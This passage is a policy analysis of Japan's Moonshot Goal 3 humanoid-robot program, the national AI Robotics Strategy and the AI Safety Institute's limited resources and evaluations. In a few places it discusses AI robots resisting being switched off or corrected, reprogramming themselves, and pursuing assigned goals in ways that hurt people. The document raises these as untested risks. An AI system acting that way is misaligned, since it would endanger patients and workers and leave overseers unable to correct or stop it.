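Foreign competition explains some of this urgency. In slides from July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) compared nine humanoid robots, none of them Japanese. Five were American, three were Chinese, and one came from the Norwegian company 1X. The office also described a shift from making robots memorize actions to making them understand the world. Developers generate large amounts of artificial data in a simulated environment, train the AI there and transfer what it has learned to a real robot. This avoids the slow collection of data from machines, which Working Group 3 had given as a reason to start early. A robot can also learn a great deal before anyone has seen it move in a real room, so testers need to find out where the simulation was wrong.

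The second plan's treatment of risk is much closer to advanced-AI safety than the first's. The government warned of chains of malfunctions that cause large failures, unclear responsibility when agents act, and AI that finds software flaws and attacks them on its own. It proposed technical standards for building control functions into models. J-AISI was to write guidelines covering agentic AI, collect information about incidents and evaluate highly capable models for threats to national security. Ministries were to create a mechanism for using the results to improve their rules, guidelines and operations. MEXT could apply such results to Goal 3.

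These measures address dangerous capabilities, especially in cyberattacks. The government still does not name loss of human control among the risks, but it touched on the subject when discussing responsibility. It distinguished a human "in the loop", who takes part in a task, from one "on the loop", who designs and monitors the process while AI does the work, and from one "in the lead", who uses AI as a tool and keeps the initiative. It wanted people to remain responsible for decisions but did not choose among the three. Goal 3's 2050 robot, which makes its own judgements in places that are hard for people to reach, would need at least a human on the loop. In a Japanese draft of the second plan, the government also proposed reconsidering the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, from which Working Group 3 had borrowed in 2019. Neither the draft nor the first plan mentions Moonshot.

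### Ten million robots by 2040

Japan prepared a separate strategy for robots in early 2026. The government set up a liaison conference for it on 16 January, with METI as the secretariat. According to the ministries' agreement on the conference, a senior official of the Cabinet Office's science and innovation secretariat was one of its two lead coordinators, and the head of MEXT's research promotion bureau was a member. The Cabinet Office and MEXT, the two bodies behind Goal 3, could therefore influence the strategy directly. Neither JST nor J-AISI was a listed member, though the chair could invite others.

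The conference adopted the AI Robotics Strategy on 26 March. According to the summary of the March version, Japan aims for more than 30% of the world market by 2040, worth 20 trillion yen, which would make it a third power in robotics beside the United States and China. A draft also included plans for international research hubs combining development with training, as Dawn reported in *Japan to set up global hubs for AI robotics research* (2026).

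The revised version has a much more concrete target: about 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040. The summary of the revised strategy dates the changes to 27 May, while The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) has the government announcing them on 30 June. The conference also added medicine, restaurants and food manufacturing to the fields it covers, which now number 18:

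- small-batch manufacturing, shipbuilding, logistics, construction and civil engineering, building work, and infrastructure maintenance
- retail, accommodation, restaurants and food manufacturing, medicine, care, and security services
- agriculture, forestry, waste disposal, disaster response, policing and defense

The idea is to put robots to work early, collect data from them, evaluate and improve the AI, and then use the better and cheaper robots in more places. This is sensible if the first robots are safe enough. It also means some of the learning happens while robots work among patients, shoppers and care home residents. The Star noted that AI robots' performance in real settings remained limited, despite huge investment.

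The robots will also need a common AI model. The strategy funds the company Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) to develop it, as Ticong reported in *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (2026). The Star, citing the Nikkei newspaper, expected the number of companies investing in Noetra to rise to 44, including car makers, electronics firms and financial companies. According to TaxHeal's *Japan's answer to its worker shortage*, a secondhand account, the work runs from fiscal 2026 to 2030 and public funding could reach one trillion yen over five years.

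That would be far more than Moonshot has received. Its main allocations up to fiscal 2021 total 195 billion yen across all its goals. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* reports that, in the month of the Moonshot update, METI decided to quadruple its AI investment to about $8 billion, with some $2.5 billion for physical AI.

| | Moonshot Goal 3 | AI Robotics Strategy |
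|---|---|---|
| Final date | 2050 | 2040 |
| Purpose | Research towards robots that learn, adapt and act alongside people | Widespread use of robots, relief of labor shortages and a large share of the world market |
| Measure of success | New abilities in robots | About 10 million robots in use and 20 trillion yen of a 60 trillion yen market |
| Main organizations | MEXT and JST | METI and other ministries, with Noetra and AIST for the shared model |

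If the robotics strategy succeeds, millions of AI robots will be working among people ten years before Moonshot is due to deliver its own under Goal 3. Moonshot researchers could still contribute methods that industry lacks, but they can no longer assume that society will have until 2050 to prepare.

For safety, the shared model may matter more than any single robot. A flaw in it could appear at once in robots used in warehouses, hospitals and policing, and a good test of it could protect all three. AIST is also one of the five research bodies that belong to J-AISI, so evaluators should find it easy to get involved early. The drawback is that AIST would be helping to judge the safety of AI it had helped to build.

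### J-AISI's resources and its robotics group

J-AISI was small for the work the government expected of it. In the first AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet had promised to double J-AISI's staff immediately and used Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people and a budget of around £100 million, as the benchmark. Three months later J-AISI had about 30 people, some of them part-time, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The report lists about 60 each for J-AISI's American counterpart and the EU's AI Office. The second plan again called for more staff with technical expertise.

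J-AISI has problems besides money. It explained that specialists are scarce and that civil service pay and conditions make them hard to recruit. It also called itself a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different rules for handling information, which makes it difficult to respond quickly. Being able to evaluate AI in-house was still one of its aims.

It had nevertheless produced practical tools. In March 2025 it extended the evaluation guide to AI that handles images and other data besides text, which is a basic requirement for assessing a robot. In September it released free software and test data for carrying out the checks in its guides. It also took part in joint tests with similar institutes abroad and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October.

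In March 2025 J-AISI set up a working group to try out safety evaluation in business, with subgroups for robotics, health care, data quality and conformity assessment. More than 30 organizations joined. The subgroups published a joint vision paper in June, chose use cases, ran evaluations and demonstrations, and reported on them twice during the year. The robotics subgroup also made a video, which J-AISI showed at the International Robot Exhibition. The conformity assessment subgroup, which studies how to certify that AI meets a standard, focused on teamwork between humans and machines, so its results may also be useful for robots.

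J-AISI's definition of AI safety suggests what such evaluations are likely to cover. It includes protecting people from physical, psychological and economic harm, along with fairness, privacy, security and transparency. For a care robot, evaluators might ask whether it could knock over a patient, make a lonely person too dependent on it or leak a medical record. A cybersecurity test would not catch the first two problems. But the definition does not mention loss of control, so a robot could pass all of these checks without anyone having tested whether it resists being switched off or corrected.

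J-AISI mentioned neither Moonshot nor JST in its account of the robotics group's first year. It gave only the total number of organizations in the four groups, so a Moonshot researcher may have taken part through a university or company. If so, J-AISI did not describe this as cooperation with Moonshot, even though MEXT and the Cabinet Office belong to both J-AISI and the program.

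## The revised robot goal and its treatment of safety, 2025 to 2026

Goal 3 reached its five-year review in 2025, the same year as the AI Promotion Act. Toshio Fukuda, then program director, reported to CSTI on 24 April in *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」【CSTI 5年目評価】* (2025). He expected his eight projects to reach their milestones for the year but called for a fundamental rethink of the remaining five years. Large language models had changed how researchers control robots, and leading companies in the United States, Europe and China were investing several hundred billion yen.

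Fukuda acknowledged that the lunar robots could not yet work autonomously, that the disaster response team had not built its planned three-ton construction machine, and that the companion robots' hardware was more advanced than their AI. He wanted to concentrate on robots that touch people, learn their preferences and do fine handwork, areas where he saw less foreign research.

### A mixed verdict and a new target

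The outside evaluators were less satisfied than Fukuda. His successor, Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo, included their findings in a July 2026 report, Kuniyoshi (2026), *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*. The evaluators called the original idea of joining AI and robots innovative and noted excellent results in individual projects. But most teams had worked on their own hardware and control software, and the evaluators doubted that Fukuda's concept of co-evolution had reached the teams. The program received a grade meaning that it was unclear whether some milestones would be reached.

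The individual projects did much better. Five of the eight received the top grade, S, including Shigeki Sugano's care robot AIREC. Kanako Harada's robot scientist received an A, while the disaster response machines and an AI system for generating hypotheses each received a B. Different people gave these grades. Under JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和 7 年度プロジェクト外部評価（事後評価）について（目標３）*, the program director evaluates the projects with help from advisers. The criteria include progress, management, research data, links with industry and dialogue with the public, but not safety or ELSI.

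CSTI decided on 28 November 2025 to continue Goal 3 with new targets. In its evaluation paper, CSTI found steady progress but judged that the situation had changed greatly since 2020. Developers in the United States and China were connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and testing them as guards and stock-takers in factories and warehouses. CSTI wanted Japan to focus on humanoids too, because most tools, objects and buildings are designed for the human body.

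| | 2030 targets set in 2020 | 2030 targets set in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Separate robots for life with people, science and difficult environments | A general-purpose autonomous humanoid AI robot |
| Achievement | Acting with people under certain rules, seeking scientific principles for particular problems, and operating autonomously in particular situations | A prototype that completes a series of tasks at a particular site despite changes, plus the foundations for a robot that can handle any situation |
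| Role of people | Supervision, in difficult environments only | Assistance |
| Outside test | Over 90% of people feel comfortable with the robot | The prototype is fit for private investment |

The 2050 targets stayed the same, including the one for a robot system that makes scientific discoveries by itself. AI has become much better at research since CSTI wrote that target. In 2026, Amano Enzyme's *AI for Science時代の科学技術・イノベーション戦略* described AI as already helping to generate hypotheses, search for experimental conditions and connect different fields. Yet CSTI removed the intermediate science target for 2030, and none of the projects chosen in 2026 is mainly about a robot scientist.

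CSTI also attached nine conditions, none of which required a safety evaluation. They covered topics such as international benchmarks, commercial use and training younger researchers, and one required a plan for working with Goal 1 on basic technology, international standards and ELSI.

### What "with human assistance" means

The original target for difficult environments used the Japanese word 監督 (supervision), while the new one uses 支援 (support or assistance). The change matters because a supervisor watches the robot and can step in, whereas a person assisting it might only help with a small task.

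The 2030 targets no longer require supervision anywhere, so a team could now meet them without showing that a person can interrupt the robot. This was not a decision to leave robots unsupervised. The old requirement had never applied to companion robots or robot scientists. Fukuda's April proposal used the phrase "with human guidance and support", which suggests that he was thinking of people teaching the robot and helping it through difficult steps. The person assisting the robot could also be a remote operator with an emergency stop.

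The 90% figure gave the public a say in whether the program had succeeded. Its loss matters less for physical safety, since people can feel comfortable with a dangerous machine. The new target still uses 違和感, the Japanese word for a sense that something is not right, but now to describe how smoothly the robot copes with changes. CSTI set no percentage and did not say who should judge. Investors will presumably ask about accidents and liability before they pay for a prototype, but they have less reason to pay for tests of dangers to other people.

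The accompanying research concept gives safety a little more room. In its September 2025 draft, MEXT asked for three things:

- a robot body with a safe and efficient structure
- intelligence that learns a task quickly from people or by trial and error
- intelligence that keeps learning about people and society, and takes ethics into account when it chooses what to do

As it had in 2020, MEXT also promised to consider a structure for involving researchers from various fields in ELSI. By then Goal 3 already had a study group on the subject.

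### What the ELSI group said about control

The study group published its findings in November 2025, in JST's *目標３ ELSI 論点整理* (2025). Toshio Tomoeda, a sociologist and adviser to Goal 3, led the group, and six outside experts took part, several of them law professors. The group met the eight project teams during fiscal 2024 and the first half of fiscal 2025. It aimed to set out the issues for researchers and said it was not trying to write detailed guidelines.

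The group covered five themes: whether to treat AI and robots together, autonomy and responsibility, data, activity on the moon, and social acceptance. The moon takes up seven of the 34 pages because two of the projects were developing lunar robots. The group decided to treat an AI robot as one thing and saw no danger of missing anything by doing so. It left issues with robots themselves to existing industrial standards, and issues with AI itself to discussions elsewhere, which it would check when necessary. This division was practical, but it left nobody in Goal 3 clearly responsible for risks that come from the AI itself.

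The group assumed conditional autonomy for 2030, with some remote operation or other outside support. It assumed that by 2050 people would give a robot a purpose and the robot would choose how to achieve it. The group compared the 2030 robot to an animal in an enclosure and the 2050 robot to an animal released into the wild. The 2050 robot would need safety mechanisms for unexpected events, as well as insurance, compensation and public agreement.

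Most of the discussion of autonomy is about who pays or takes the blame after an accident. If a robot is a tool, existing law can usually hold the operator responsible, but this is harder when the robot has learned to act on standards different from those it started with. Insurance might not solve this either. An insurer normally pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the maker of the faulty product, but the group noted that insurers often do not understand advanced AI well enough to do this.

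Even obedience can be dangerous. The group imagined a self-driving car that keeps exactly to the speed limit while everyone around it drives faster, and so causes congestion or a collision. It saw three ways out:

- Developers could let robots interpret rules flexibly, as people do, but their behavior would become harder to predict.
- Legislators could write every exception into the law, which would take an enormous effort.
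- Legislators could make separate rules for robots and require people to allow for them, for example by keeping out of a self-driving car's way.

The group addressed advanced-AI safety in two places, whereas the 2019 working group had discussed safe stopping in detail but not advanced-AI safety. In one, the group wrote that a robot that sets its own tasks might create an existential risk to humanity, and that work on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) would then have to deal with this. It was unsure whether such a robot would ever exist, and in a later passage thought it probably would not.

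The second passage is more useful because it applies even if robots have no purposes of their own. Existing safety standards limit a robot's force and speed but assume a human gives the commands. The group saw AI taking over that role as one of the biggest challenges ahead. As robots gain more freedom, they might reprogram themselves, rebuild their functions or change their bodies. They might also pursue a goal somebody gave them in a way that hurts people. The group wrote that the question would ultimately be how to limit this freedom.

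That is a good description of how people could lose control of a robot that is doing what they asked. The group then placed responsibility with whoever had set the goal and the limits. This may make developers more careful, but the group did not suggest how they should set those limits, test them or keep them in force after the robot has changed itself. It expected robotics to adopt answers from the wider debate on artificial general intelligence.

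The group said little about human oversight as a separate topic. It thought people would always have to take part in disaster response, because almost every disaster is new. It also remarked that Western Christian cultures tend to dislike autonomous machines, and mentioned the demand for human decisions in the law of war. But this demand is not just a foreign one, since Japan's own Social Principles of Human-Centric AI contain something similar.

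The group did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process or J-AISI, and it mentioned the AI Promotion Act only in a note on government policy. It examined the European Union's AI Act much more closely and worried, for instance, that the ban on inferring emotions at work could cover a robot that notices a colleague's bad mood and offers advice. The Hiroshima code's list of risks to test includes AI that controls physical systems, so it would have been at least as relevant to the question of limits.

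The group treated privacy more thoroughly. It doubted that consent still protects people well when many systems collect and combine data about them. Shimizu (2025), in *Exploring Human and AI Robot "Symbiosis" from an "Infrastructure" Perspective*, found a similar problem by observing and interviewing the researchers on one of the eight projects, Awareness AI. They envisioned robots as an almost invisible part of daily life that monitors people's bodies and influences their behavior. Shimizu saw a conflict between consent and constant monitoring, and a danger that people would come to accept control of their behavior as normal. People could lose some control in this way even if the system worked as planned.

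JST's outside evaluators welcomed the publication of the ELSI report and hoped it would help similar robot research. The new call for projects had opened before the report came out.

### How the call defined success

The call opened on 28 October 2025, a month before CSTI formally decided to continue the goal, and closed on 7 January 2026, according to a March 2026 JST paper with the same title as Kuniyoshi's report. In *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*, Kuniyoshi told applicants he wanted "true general-purpose autonomy", meaning a robot that can do basically anything a person can and adapt quickly to new work. Extensive training on one action would not be enough.

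Applicants for the larger projects had to propose a task, the conditions under which the robot would perform it, and disturbances to test whether it could carry on. Kuniyoshi illustrated this with a robot that helps someone get dressed:

- Task: the robot hears "please dress", takes clothes from a drawer, spreads them out, undoes the buttons, helps the person put them on and fastens them.
- Conditions: these include the type of clothes, how someone has folded them, the person's posture and whether the robot has general or specialized hands.
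- Disturbances: the clothes are not where the robot expects them, a fastened button comes undone or a sleeve is inside out.

This is a demanding test of ability, and much closer to real care work than somersaults are. But it disturbs only the clothes. In a care home, the person is just as likely to cause a disturbance by pulling an arm away, losing balance or deciding not to get dressed after all.

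The test also measures only whether the robot finishes the task. A robot that forces a person's stiff arm into a sleeve passes, while one that stops because the person cries out fails. Teams could correct this by recording the force on the person's body, near misses, and how quickly the robot stops when told to, and by counting a justified stop as a success. J-AISI's guide to evaluating AI safety could have helped them choose further measures.

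Kuniyoshi's second example was a robot climbing scaffolding on a construction site, where the disturbances were obstacles or missing parts. Again, he did not ask what would happen to the workers below if the robot fell.

In the call, Kuniyoshi asked for "appropriate interaction" with the person being dressed and expected new kinds of robot bodies to help assure safety and reliability. He required work on ELSI only from the largest projects. The examples were only illustrations, and teams were free to measure harm, but he did not ask any applicant to do so.

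According to Kuniyoshi, by 2028 the program should demonstrate a robot completing at least one task that earlier robots could not do, despite some disturbance. By 2030 a prototype should complete tasks from at least two kinds of workplace, with human assistance, and researchers should have established the basic technology for a theory of safe cooperation between people and robots. That work could lead to proper safety tests, but Kuniyoshi did not specify how safe a robot must be.

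### The 14 projects

In July 2026 Kuniyoshi reported that 14 of 53 applicants had succeeded. More than half of the project managers were in their forties or younger because he wanted researchers who would still be active in 2050.

| Type of research | Projects | Maximum direct costs per project | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 3 | 3 billion yen over five years | A whole robot, industrial partners and work on ELSI |
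| Specialized | 4 | 1 billion yen over five years | The robot's intelligence or its body |
| Elemental | 7 | 100 million yen over three years, with a possible two-year extension | New ideas that might change how people build robots |

At these limits the 14 projects would cost 13.7 billion yen before any extensions, much less than the investments Fukuda had described. Kuniyoshi therefore wanted Goal 3 to compete differently. He said American and Chinese developers relied on huge amounts of simulated or recorded data, whereas Goal 3's robots would learn from a few experiences while working, and their safety and reliability would be a selling point. But a robot that learns while working may also make mistakes while working, so this strategy needs good safety tests more than the American and Chinese approach does.

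Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University took over AIREC and aims to have it change an adult's diaper by 2030. This involves turning, wiping and dressing a patient, so the team will face the problems of the dressing example in a more delicate task. Kento Kawaharazuka of the University of Tokyo is developing humanoids that learn from people and pass their skills on to other robots. Jun Morimoto of Kyoto University wants a humanoid to decide for itself what to try next and gradually extend its abilities. Each idea could make robots much more useful. However, sharing skills could also spread faulty behavior from one robot to many, and letting a robot direct its own learning makes it harder to know in advance what it will be able to do. The teams have not explained in their published summaries how they will deal with either problem.

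One of the smallest projects has the most original safety work. Kenjiro Tadakuma of the University of Osaka is designing a robot hand and arm that stay fairly safe even when the software fails. Engineers usually rely on sensors to detect danger and a controller to stop the machine. Tadakuma wants to build much of the protection into the mechanism by using fewer motors than joints and linking the joints so that they move together. The arm would give way when pushed sideways but still support a load against gravity. By 2028 the project should have a working hand that is unlikely to get into a position where it could cause a serious accident.

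The hand would limit the force of a dangerous squeeze whether the software ordered it because of a learning error, a hacker or a badly chosen goal. This protection therefore helps a little with advanced-AI safety as well as physical safety. It cannot prevent harm that requires no force, as when a robot gives a patient the wrong pills or leaves a gas tap open.

Several other projects deal with safe contact. One at the University of Osaka is developing movements that remain stable after an unexpected touch. Another, at the Institute of Science Tokyo, uses signals from the body to determine how much force people find comfortable when a robot helps them move.

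Work on ethical behavior is harder to find. In April 2025 Fukuda proposed that robots should judge right and wrong under limited conditions by 2030. MEXT and Kuniyoshi kept a milder version, behavior that takes ethics into account, but none of the 14 projects has made ethical judgement a main milestone. Chihiro Nakagawa of Osaka Metropolitan University comes closest, with a robot on wheeled feet for pavements and other public spaces. Nakagawa will use virtual reality to find out when people feel frightened or obstructed, and plans to build laws, ethics and social norms into the design. This approach leaves ethical judgement to people, which is probably more achievable by 2028 than a robot with moral judgement of its own.

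### The additions that Kuniyoshi wanted

Kuniyoshi was not fully satisfied with the selection and asked to add several themes if the government could provide more money. He marked this proposal as still under discussion. One theme was safety and trustworthiness "as a system", which he explained as the ability to learn from people, communicate with them and behave accordingly. Another was intelligence that respects people's values and feelings. He also wanted robots that can judge and act for themselves when communications fail.

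The last of these is a safety problem. A robot that loses contact with its operator cannot always stop safely, since it may be halfway up a scaffold or holding a patient. It needs some freedom to reach a safe state, and its makers have to decide how much. Kuniyoshi described the theme as an ability to be developed and did not mention limits. A sensible project would study both the ability and its limits, for example by allowing the robot to put the patient down but not to begin another task.

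The question also affects cooperation with Goal 1. To meet CSTI's condition on this, Kuniyoshi suggested that operators could control Goal 3's humanoids through the remote operation system developed under Goal 1. This would let people take over, at least while the connection lasts. He promised further talks on standards and related matters, but did not give the specific plan for ELSI that CSTI had asked for.

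JST's list of projects selected in fiscal 2026 contains only the original 14. It includes no separate project on system safety or on what a robot should do when nobody can reach it, though the existing teams may have taken up some of the proposed themes.
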